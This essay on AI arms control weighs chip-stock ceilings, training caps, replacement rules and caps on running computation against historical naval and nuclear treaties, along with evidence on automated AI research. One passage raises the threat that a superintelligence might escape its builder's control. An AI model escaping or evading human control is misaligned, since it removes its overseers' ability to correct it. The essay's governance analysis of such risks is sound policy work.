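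Power is another possible unit. Inspectors can estimate a data centre's consumption from its grid connection and cooling equipment without opening a server. But a ceiling in megawatts doesn't limit the computing capacity a party gains from more efficient chips. A B200 draws up to 1,000 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the B200 does about 2.3 times as much computation, or about 1.6 times as much per watt.

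Suppose a party that owns a million H100s replaces them all with as many B200s as its ceiling allows:

| The ceiling counts | B200s allowed | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 2.28 million | 1,000 MW |
| Power | 700,000 | 1.59 million | 700 MW |
| Dies | 500,000 | 1.14 million | 500 MW |
| Memory | 444,000 | 1.01 million | 444 MW |
| Operations per second | 440,000 | 1.00 million | 440 MW |

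*The million H100s draw 700 MW, not counting cooling and other equipment.*

Counting chips by memory instead of operations makes little difference for the B200, because Nvidia increased both by about the same factor. It matters more for the H200, which has the H100's processor but 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more memory bandwidth. A party under a ceiling on operations could replace every H100 with an H200 and run considerably more long-context agents, and only a separate limit on memory would restrain this.

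### What the treaties let parties replace

The Washington Naval Treaty had the most detailed replacement rules. Its drafters did not expect warships to last forever (Naval Gazing, 2018). The *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) barred navies from starting new battleships for ten years from November 1921, except for two British ships and some French and Italian tonnage. After that, a navy could replace any battleship completed at least 20 years earlier. The new ship had to stay within the treaty's limits on size and guns, and the navy had to scrap the old one within 18 months of completing its successor.

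Navies could add up to 3,000 tons to an existing battleship to protect it against air and submarine attack, but most could not change its side armour or main guns. In the 1920s, the United States and Britain still argued over whether the treaty allowed a navy to increase the range of a ship's guns by raising their maximum elevation.

Later treaties extended the delay. The London treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) continued the pause on replacing battleships through 1936. Its successor (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) classed battleships as over-age only after 26 years. Aircraft carriers were less mature, and the Washington treaty classed all those existing or under construction in 1921 as experimental, which let navies replace them at any age within their tonnage limits. AI chips become outdated within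 a few years, so they resemble those carriers more than battleships.

The nuclear treaties contained broader permissions. Article IV of SALT I (Aerospace Corporation, *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of*, 2021) allowed both sides to modernize and replace their missiles and launchers. They agreed not to enlarge missile silos significantly, which they took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent of a silo's existing dimensions. This limit was ambiguous because widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by 32 percent, while also deepening it by 15 percent brings the increase to 52 percent. SALT II resolved this by capping the increase in volume at 32 percent, whichever dimension a party changed.

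Both sides had good reasons to want replacement. Rocket fuel and electronics age, and a government that relies on missiles for deterrence needs to know that they will work. Old missiles can also be dangerous to their owners. SALT I let the United States replace 54 older land-based launchers for the liquid-fuelled Titan II with launchers on submarines, but it kept the old ones. In 1980 a Titan II exploded in its Arkansas silo after a maintenance accident and killed an airman. New START's preamble also links reductions to keeping arsenals safe and secure.

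Allowing modernization also permitted improvements that the other side had hoped to stop. SALT I prohibited converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States declared on its own that it would consider any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light missile to be heavy. The Soviet Union then replaced many SS-11s with the much larger SS-19. SALT II defined a heavy missile as anything heavier than the SS-19, the heaviest light missile already in service. This definition allowed the increase in missile size that had already happened and ruled out only further increases.

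According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (2021), the United States entered the SALT II talks seeking restraints on qualitative developments. The treaty permitted each side to flight-test and deploy only one new type of light land-based missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from an existing type, or if it used a different number of stages or kind of fuel. The 5 percent margin allowed small improvements and repairs.

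Disputes arose here too, despite a precise definition. The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one new type and described the SS-25 as a modernized SS-13. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a second new type because it estimated that the missile's throw-weight was more than 5 percent greater than the SS-13's.

New START dropped restrictions of this kind. It generally allowed modernization, and according to the commentary for the Senate, each party could deploy new types of missiles and bombers within the overall limits. If a weapon fell outside the treaty's definitions, either side could raise it in a joint commission. Because New START counted warheads, restricting the missile itself was less necessary.

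### How fast chips improve and how long they last

Chips improve much faster than missiles or ships, so allowing modernization under a ceiling permits a larger gain in capability. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the B200, announced in 2024, performs about seven times as many, an increase of about 60 percent a year. Operations per watt rose by about 30 percent a year over that period. Part of the gain in speed came from putting two dies in one package, so under a treaty that counted dies, performance per counted unit would have risen by less than 40 percent a year.

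There is less evidence about how long AI chips last. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, but that is an accounting estimate, and many older chips stay in use after newer ones arrive. Heavy use causes failures. Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips a year. Technicians can return some faulty chips to service, so the rate of permanent loss is probably lower.

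A simple case shows how these two rates combine. A party has a million H100s, the best chips available when the treaty begins, and a fifth of the original stock wears out each year. The party replaces each worn-out chip with the best one on sale, and the best chips improve 1.6-fold a year. After five years, it still has a million chips, but they have the capacity of 5.1 million H100s. If it instead replaced all its chips in the fifth year, the figure would be 10.5 million.

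A ceiling on the number of chips also encourages early replacement, because the owner has a reason to scrap a working H100 to make room for something better. A minimum age for replacement, like the Washington treaty's 20 years, would reduce this. With a five-year minimum, a party whose chips were all new could not upgrade working chips for five years. It could then replace the whole stock at once, so staggered dates would be safer.

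### Four rules for replacing chips

Negotiators could choose among four basic rules for replacing chips. The table shows what each would do to a stock of a million H100s if the only newer chip were the B200. The last row assumes that 10 percent of the remaining chips fail permanently each year.

| Rule | Stock afterwards | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free replacement, one for one | 1,000,000 B200s | 2.28 million | 1,000 MW |
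| Replacement at equal capacity | 440,000 B200s | 1.00 million | 440 MW |
| No new types | 1,000,000 H100s | 1.00 million | 700 MW |
| No replacement, after five years | 590,000 H100s | 0.59 million | 413 MW |

*Power is the maximum draw of the chips alone.*

Replacement rules also affect verification. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could show what the chips are doing and reduce the number of inspections needed. These mechanisms are likely to be most secure if designers build them into new chips, so a rule that slows replacement would delay them.

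*Free replacement* is the easiest rule to check, since inspectors only need to count chips. Owners also adopt chips with verification features quickly, because they want the extra capacity. But the rule barely limits chip quality, and total power consumption rises by 43 percent in this case even though each operation takes less energy.

*Replacement at equal capacity* would require the party to retire about 2.3 H100s for every B200 it installs. This would save 260 megawatts, or about 2.3 terawatt-hours a year if the chips ran constantly at full power. But owners would have little financial reason to switch. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a B200 would use about $415 less electricity a year than the H100s it replaces, and it costs tens of thousands of dollars. Most owners would keep their H100s until they failed. If governments wanted chips with verification features sooner, they would have to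 require or subsidize the exchange.

The order of the exchange also matters much more for chips than it did for ships. Under SALT I, parties began dismantling old launchers when the replacement submarine started its sea trials. If a party could install 440,000 B200s one month before destroying its million H100s, it would temporarily have twice its permitted capacity. At 40 percent utilization, the extra chips could perform about 10^27 FLOP that month, twice the computation used to train Grok 4. A treaty could prevent this by requiring parties to exchange chips in small batches or to disconnect the old ones first.

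A rule of *no new types* lets a party replace a failed H100 only with another H100 or an equally old design. It resembles a ban on developing, testing, producing and deploying weapons in an agreed performance category, which *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments* (Dudzinsky and Digby, 1976) describes as the most restrictive form of qualitative constraint. Factories would have to keep making old designs, and owners would forgo further energy savings. Chinese manufacturers would be left with weaker designs than Nvidia's, so China would probably object.

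A treaty could make this rule less rigid in two ways, both drawn from SALT II. It could define a new type as a chip that differs by more than 5 percent in speed, memory, memory bandwidth or connection speed, so that adding a small security circuit would probably not create a new type. It could also allow each party one new type if it had built-in verification features and no more capacity than the chip it replaced. Gessert and Cover's distinction between destabilizing improvements and mere "product improvements" supports such exceptions, but they warn that it depends on the existing military balance rather than on the technology. For example, better energy efficiency is harmless under a ceiling on operations but would increase capacity under a ceiling on power.

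Under *no replacement*, the ceiling falls as the stock shrinks, and breakout time lengthens. Owners would hoard spare parts and run their chips more gently, so the decline could be slower than 10 percent a year. The rule would also favour whichever party had bought its chips most recently. Verification features could only be retrofitted to existing chips or servers, which would probably make them easier to tamper with. Hospitals, laboratories and companies that depend on current AI services would gradually lose capacity, unless software improved fast enough to compensate.

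## How numbers of chips turn into capability

Numbers can make up for poor quality in nuclear forces. If one warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, two have a 75 percent chance. But owning more warheads does not help designers build a better one, so a treaty can limit numbers and improvement separately.

This separation is harder to maintain for AI chips. A developer with spare chips can let a model attempt a problem many times, which works much like firing a second warhead. It can also run copies of the model as research assistants, which may find ways to improve the next model. Neither activity counts toward a training cap, because both are inference.

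### More attempts at the same problem

The clearest public measurements of how extra inference affects capability come from mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has catalogued problems posed by Paul Erdős, 652 of which were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 that he considered both significant and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models did on them. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its answer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

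Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups:

| Attempts counted | Total cost | Problems solved | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per problem, up to $300 | about $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| The same attempts, up to about $560 | about $37,000 | 3 | $12,000 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

*The middle row's total adds up the individual costs, and the last column divides the two before it.*

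The middle row exists because of a pricing problem, which Adamczewski and Bloom explain in a footnote in *FrontierMath Erdős*. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they metered it at an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Failed attempts therefore cost between $545 and $572 before they stopped. One of the longer attempts disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931, at a cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left the result out of the official score.

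Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent about eleven times as much as in the official run and got two and a half times as many solutions. Five solutions are too few to fit a curve to, but smaller and smaller returns are what a simple model predicts. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) summarizes a model by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. If H is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length L is

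P = 0.5^(L/H)

On average, the agent then needs 1/P attempts for one success:

| Task length | Chance per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| H | 50% | 2 |
| 2H | 25% | 4 |
| 5H | 3.1% | 32 |
| 10H | 0.1% | 1,024 |

Doubling the number of attempts extends the agent's reach by only one H. Each attempt at a longer task also takes more computation, so a task ten times as long takes roughly 5,000 times the computation. Ord warns that charts of inference scaling can hide this growth because they often have a logarithmic horizontal axis. A straight line on such a chart means that each further gain takes several times as much computation as the one before.

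The model treats attempts as independent, but the Erdős results suggest that they are not. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but failed in all 172 attempts at 56 other problems. If each of those 172 attempts had had even a 1.7 percent chance of success, there would have been a 95 percent chance of at least one solution. Repetition mainly helps with problems that an AI model can solve some of the time, such as the two that Astra solved once in three attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similarly modest gain in an earlier test. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs and eight in the two combined, so twice the computation solved a third more problems.

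Repetition also works only if the developer can recognize a success. Lean checks for success automatically, but in most fields a developer has to pick the right answer out of many wrong ones. There is less evidence about copies that cooperate. Adamczewski and Bloom let each model delegate work to helper agents, but they cite tests on another set of open conjectures in which a setup with helper agents was no more accurate than a basic one.

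Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. It is hard to tell how much of this jump came from a better model and how much from more computation, because AI companies usually disclose little about the cost of such results or the number of failures.

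### What inference does to a training threshold

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that rapid growth of inference after deployment could "derail" governance based on training thresholds. A model trained below the threshold could then do what had previously required a model above it. By October 2025, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord had softened this, writing that such growth could potentially undermine these measures.

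Ord treats inference during training separately. A developer can run a model for a long time to get better answers than it normally gives, train it to produce those answers directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. Ord thinks the effects could range from a revival of pre-training to a form of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A treaty could count this inference towards the cap on the model being trained, but not inference after deployment, which begins when training has ended and can continue for years.

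In a reply to Ord, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that reasoning was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Setting the cap ten times lower would offset a gain of that size, but the gain depends on how much computation each user devotes to a problem, so no single correction fits every case. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* goes beyond adjusting the cap and proposes three reforms to governance that centres on training.

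A chip stock limit restrains this use of inference better than a training cap does, because a party that uses more computation for each task can work on fewer tasks at once. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, a stock that could run 20 million copies of a model can handle only 200,000 tasks at the same pace. This is probably why Ord expects inference scaling to reduce the impact of the first human-level models, since their owners could run fewer of them.

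A stock limit would still let a party concentrate on a few important problems. Astra's proof of problem 126 in the official run took 16 hours and cost $247, or about $15 an hour. At $2 per H100-hour, that pays for fewer than eight H100s, and the MIRI draft allows 16 outside supervision, although a model like Astra may need more memory than eight H100s have. All of Epoch AI's attempts would have taken roughly 8×10^22 operations at 20 percent utilization, less than a tenth of the draft's cap for one training run. A single success can also be worth more than a missile hit, because anyone can reuse a proof or a hacking method.

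Even so, inference currently weakens the comparison with arms control only moderately. Astra solved problems that four other models could not solve with the same budget, but it failed to solve dozens of problems after repeated attempts. How close a model comes to solving a problem still depends heavily on how its developer trained it, which a training cap restricts.

### Copies that do research

Automated research is a more serious problem. Copies of a model can write code, run experiments and help researchers find better training methods. These methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so the next model is more capable and its copies are better at research.

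According to Anthropic figures from September 2026, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. On more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least does large parts under close human direction. Anthropic found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

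Anthropic calculated these shares itself from internal records such as Slack messages. The shares measure who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35.

The number of agents is more useful for judging the effect of a chip limit. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply that one H100-equivalent can run 1.25 agents on long texts. At that rate, 30,000 agents need about 24,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's own models may well need more chips per agent than Kimi K2.6 does, but a treaty that halved the company's chips would probably leave plenty for research agents. It would have more effect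 on the experiments that the agents run.

### How much faster research has become

In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since reached a higher figure after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

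The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. On that estimate, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

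The evidence has several weaknesses. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

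The result also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The starting period matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found acceleration on three of four measures by April and traced it to reasoning models. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI assistance played a larger role in late 2025.

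In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, putting their productivity with the company's best internal model at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

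Even accurate answers would not directly measure progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers a guess that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic's own estimate implied a factor of about 40, which the author considers far too high.

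METR's finding is still the best available evidence, and it partly supersedes Anthropic's August judgement. They do not strictly contradict each other, since METR's data run through October and its interval extends well below a doubling. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he promises the company's own analysis within weeks.

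An acceleration of this size would considerably shorten the useful life of a fixed training cap. If total progress on Ho and colleagues' scale rose 1.9-fold and computation contributed no more than before, methods and data would have to contribute about 0.8 units a year, up from 0.3. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would then take about one year instead of 2.6. Developers under a low cap would probably not progress that fast, since some methods only help in large runs, but a cap without restrictions on research would not affect most of this process.

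### When automated research sustains itself

Faster progress at Anthropic does not show that AI research can now accelerate without further outside help. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues with no growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. In their basic model, this happens when

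a + b × c > 1

Each term gives the percentage effect of a 1 percent increase:

- *a* is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on the amount of new improvement that researchers find each year. It is usually below 1, because good ideas get harder to find.
- *b* is the effect of AI capability on that yearly improvement.
- *c* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

If the sum is 0.8, then when efficiency doubles, researchers add 1.74 times as much efficiency each year (2^0.8) to a base twice as large, so the growth rate falls by 13 percent. If the sum is 1.2, they add 2.3 times as much, and the growth rate rises by 15 percent.

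Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself only if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived. This estimate comes from engineers' reported gains, which are unreliable, and they believe the effect has been increasing. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

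Two further complications make a temporary spurt more likely than the basic model suggests. First, AI may help with only part of the work. If a training system spends half its computation on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it cannot, even eliminating the first half would only double overall efficiency. Second, AI may improve mainly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and improve less at economically useful work. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months but said it was not confident in that conclusion.

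The model also suggests that a chip stock limit restrains quality as well as numbers. Today better models bring in revenue, which companies spend on more chips, and they use those chips for larger training runs, more experiments and more research agents. A limit on the stock would stop this feedback loop. Progress would then roughly follow the basic model, which holds computation fixed, and on the present estimate growth would gradually slow. A training cap without a chip limit would let the supply of chips for agents and small experiments keep growing. If the effect of each point passed 15 percent, however, research could keep accelerating even with a frozen stock until it reached some other bottleneck.

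Automated research therefore weakens the frame more than repeated attempts do. It undermines the idea that a training cap alone controls improvement, and it gives a chip limit a role that launcher ceilings never had. The size of the effect is uncertain, but METR's assessment suggests it is not only a future possibility.

### A cap on the rate of running

Aguirre's proposed cap on running computation addresses this gap. It would limit an AI system to 10^20 operations a second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The cap is meant to stop a system from becoming much more powerful after training just by thinking faster or more.

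At that level, the cap would not affect the uses of inference described here. An attempt at an Erdős problem on eight H100s runs at a rate tens of thousands of times below the cap. If 30,000 research agents each ran a model with 100 billion active parameters at 50 tokens a second, they would together perform about 3×10^17 operations a second, or 0.3 percent of the limit. The cap would restrict only much larger systems, such as ten million of these agents working as one.

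A lower number would make it hard to decide how to count copies of a model. If inspectors counted each copy separately, a developer could run as many as it liked. If they counted all copies together, a cap low enough to stop 30,000 research agents would also stop any chat service with 30,000 simultaneous users. The rule would need to define a system by whether its copies work towards a shared goal, and inspectors would have to see what the agents were doing to determine that, because the number of operations would not show it.

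Alternatively, an agreement could limit the computation that a company uses for AI research. Anthropic's September figures suggest that companies can already sort their computing by purpose. In a sample week in July, safety work took up about 6 percent of the computation Anthropic used for AI research, and 12 percent of the computation used for research carried out by AI itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that when work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Under a treaty, companies would have a strong reason to count such work as safety work, so inspectors would need access to the underlying records.

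A cap on the rate of computation also does not limit the total. A system that ran at 10^20 operations a second for a year would perform about 3×10^27 operations, six times the computation used to train Grok 4. A patient developer could still do a very large amount of reasoning or research, but it would take longer, giving people more time to examine the results before the system acted on them.

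## Choosing one kind of limit or combining them

The oldest argument for choosing one kind of limit over the other comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who claimed in 1958 that races in numbers are more likely to end in war than races in quality, so treaties should limit numbers. For AI, that would favour a chip ceiling over a training cap. The argument depends on technological leads being short, and in AI they may not be.

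### Why Huntington feared numbers more than quality

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, gives two reasons why a qualitative race is safer than a quantitative one. The first is that a new weapon evens out the balance of power, because it makes the old stock less valuable and both sides start again from nearly the same point. In a race of numbers, the side with more money and determination gets ahead and usually stays ahead, and its rival may attack before the gap becomes too large to close.

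HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, reduced Britain's lead over Germany in battleships. Britain had 63 battleships of the older kind to Germany's 26, a lead of 2.4 to 1. In 1908 it had authorized 12 of the new kind to Germany's nine, a lead of only 1.3 to 1. Britain then rebuilt its advantage by building more ships.

Huntington thought a lead in quality is "always lost", because scientists in rival countries work on the same problems and tend to solve them at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a hydrogen weapon only ten months after.

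The other reason is the burden at home. Adding weapons takes ever more money and people from civilian life, and governments stir up hostility to justify the sacrifice. Replacing old weapons with new ones need not cost more. British naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, even though the navy introduced the Dreadnought in that period.

Huntington also expected a limit on one kind of competition to push states towards the other. He warned that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles might be disastrous if it set off a race in aircraft and bases.

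### How well the argument holds up

When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, the editors classified Huntington's 13 races by type, drawing on the work of other scholars. Leaving out the US–Soviet race, which was still going on, their list gives these totals:

| Type of race | Races | War | Agreement | Petered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
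| Wholly or partly quality | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The pattern supports Huntington only weakly. If the type of race made no difference, a split at least this favourable to his theory would still occur about one time in eight. The five races that ended in war led to only two wars, four of them to the Second World War, so they are hardly independent cases.

The editors suggest that governments expecting to fight soon need more of the weapons they already have, while governments competing for long-term supremacy have time for research that takes decades. If so, a race in numbers would be more a sign of coming war than a cause of it, and limiting numbers would do less to keep the peace. Huntington himself thought that a state that stopped innovating and multiplied its existing weapons was probably preparing to attack.

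The opposite worry is that a breakthrough, such as MIRVs, makes a surprise attack more tempting. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, added that the Soviet Union might make a breakthrough first and use its advantage before the West caught up.

Parts of Huntington's essay support this worry. He held that war is most likely early in a race and just before superiority passes from one side to the other. He also described a qualitative race as a series of new races, which suggests that it keeps returning to its most dangerous phase. Huntington could reply that the early danger comes from the political challenge to the existing balance, which happens only once, and that a new weapon doesn't change either side's aims. That reply is fair if both sides expect to keep up, but a government that expects to fall behind permanently has a reason to act early. Huntington noted that some Americans urged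 preventive action before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

Reducing numbers carries risks too. *Arms Races and War Initiation* examines a formal model by Intriligator and Brito in which some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races lead to war. Disarming could lead to war, for example, because a small hidden stock matters more when both sides have few weapons. But according to the article, the model's results depend on questionable assumptions about when a nuclear attack would start and what a nuclear war would be like.

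Huntington also prefers limits on numbers because he believes governments can control numbers more easily than scientific progress. But governments don't have to build a weapon just because it is technically possible, since officials decide which programmes to fund and which to give up in negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defences in 1972, while both were still developing them. Qualitative limits are therefore feasible when governments want them, although commercial research makes AI harder to control than missile defence, which only governments bought.

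### Whether a lead in AI would last

So far AI has mostly fitted Huntington's description. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by roughly six or seven months, and methods spread through publications, staff who change jobs, and distillation. If that continues, neither country has much reason to fear permanent inferiority.

Automated research could change this. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead, which is 0.32 units on Ho and colleagues' scale at the frontier's usual pace of 0.55 units a year. If the leader then progresses 1.9 times as fast, the rate METR found at Anthropic, and its rival keeps to the usual pace, the gap grows to 0.82 units after a year. The rival would need about 18 months to cover that at its own pace.

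The lead becomes permanent only if the rival never speeds up. If the rival automates its own research a year later and reaches the same pace, the gap stays at 0.82 units, but the time needed to cover it falls to a little over nine months. Huntington's theory would then still be roughly right. If the acceleration sustains itself, even a small head start could keep growing, and the rival would have good reason to sabotage the leader's data centres or do something worse.

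Huntington's point about cost fits AI poorly. New warships replaced old ones without increasing the naval budget, but developers have improved AI models largely by buying more chips, so a race in AI quality is also a race in numbers. His theory also leaves out the danger that concerns MIRI most, that a superintelligence might escape its builder's control. Even a perfectly balanced race in quality offers no protection against that.

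The case for restraining quality is therefore stronger for AI than Huntington's theory suggests. It is strongest if automated research makes leads last or if advanced models are dangerous to their owners. If neither is true, the ordinary concerns of arms control, such as numbers and breakout, matter more.

### Matching limits to aims

*Arms Control and Arms Race* lists three traditional aims of arms control, which are to make war less likely, to make it less destructive and to reduce the cost of preparing for it. An AI agreement could have several other aims, and each calls for a different limit:

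| Aim | Per-run training cap | Chip stock limit | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a new dangerous model | strong at first, weaker as methods improve | weak unless extremely low | limits on research and post-training |
| Slow the effects on jobs | little effect on existing models | direct, but efficiency erodes it | rules for particular occupations |
| Slow military use | little effect on existing models | weak, because armed forces can take priority | rules on what commanders may delegate |
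| Keep a balance between states | equal for new models | depends on the agreed ratio | limits on hidden research |
| Lengthen breakout time | almost none | in proportion to the cut | control of chip production |

*The entries are judgements based on the effects of each limit.*

At 1.25 agents per H100-equivalent, the figure for long texts, the 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States at the end of 2025 could run 17.5 million agents at once, or about a tenth of the American labour force of around 170 million. If the computation each agent needs falls threefold a year and the chip stock triples each year, there could be one agent per worker after about a year. Freezing the stock would extend that to about two years, and halving it first would add another seven or eight months. An agent is not equivalent to a worker, so these figures show only roughly how long a ceiling on the stock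 could delay effects on jobs.

A stock limit does much less to slow military use. If a treaty cut the national stock from a million H100s to 100,000, the government could still give the army 10,000 of them, enough to run about 200,000 copies of a large model, and leave civilian users with less.

Rules on use suit this aim better. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that Chinese forces want AI to speed up their decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports his fear that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Such a rule does not limit the quality or the number of systems.

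### Equal caps and unequal stocks

A training cap can set one number for both countries. If the United States and China may each train models using up to 10^24 FLOP, neither has to accept a smaller allowance than the other. But the leader gives up more under an equal cap. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China, and it could no longer use that advantage for larger training runs.

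Under the MIRI draft, the country with the best models when the agreement starts keeps its lead for a while. Each country keeps its existing models, and methods must improve for one to four years before new models can match the old frontier. The leading country also keeps its larger chip stock, so it can run more copies and more small experiments.

Negotiators can also set an equal cap that restrains only one side. With the chips each country had at the end of 2025, a cap of 10^28 FLOP would allow any 100-day run that China could carry out but not the largest American ones, which could reach 4.9×10^28.

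A stock ceiling makes the choice of ratio unavoidable. Starting from 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, five possible rules give these results:

| Rule | US ceiling | China's ceiling | Ratio | US lead from larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 14 million | 2 million | 7:1 | 7 months |
| Halve both | 7 million | 1 million | 7:1 | 7 months |
| 5:3, same total | 10 million | 6 million | 1.7:1 | 2 months |
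| Equal, same total | 8 million | 8 million | 1:1 | none |
| Equal at China's level | 2 million | 2 million | 1:1 | none |

*The last column uses Ho and colleagues' scale and assumes that each side puts the same share of its chips into its largest run. It ignores differences in methods.*

The United States would have to give up 86 percent of its chips to match China's stock. If both countries had the same ceiling and the combined total stayed the same, the United States would still have to give up 43 percent, and China could quadruple its stock. Neither government is likely to accept the other's preferred option without something in return.

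Huntington found the same pattern in earlier negotiations. The stronger side proposes a freeze or a temporary halt, and the weaker side proposes parity or deep cuts to a common low level. Winston Churchill repeatedly offered Germany a pause in naval construction between 1912 and 1914, when Britain was ahead, and the Germans saw no benefit in it. Huntington concluded that most disarmament proposals are moves in the arms race.

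Unequal ratios can last, however. From the mid-eighteenth century until the 1840s, both Britain and France accepted a French navy roughly two thirds as strong as the British one. Japan accepted a smaller battleship fleet in 1922 as part of a wider settlement in the Far East. The arrangement broke down in 1934, after groups that rejected Japanese inferiority had gained control of the government. Huntington argues that a state that retreats further from its goal needs compensation on other issues. China's compensation might be access to chips, trade concessions or a promise that the ratio will move towards parity.

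The costs of the race also affect the chance of a deal. Argentina and Chile ended their naval race in 1902 because both were running out of money. When Russia proposed in 1899 that countries stop increasing their military budgets for five years, a German delegate replied that Germany was growing richer and could easily afford its army. The American AI industry can still raise huge sums, so economic pressure alone is unlikely to make the United States accept a ceiling soon.

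A ratio based on existing holdings also rewards whoever builds fastest before the count. Weapon developers rushed to conduct large nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit took effect, and chip owners would have a similar reason to install as many chips as possible. An agreement could prevent this by counting holdings as of an earlier date, but both sides would then have to reconstruct old records.

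### Combined limits

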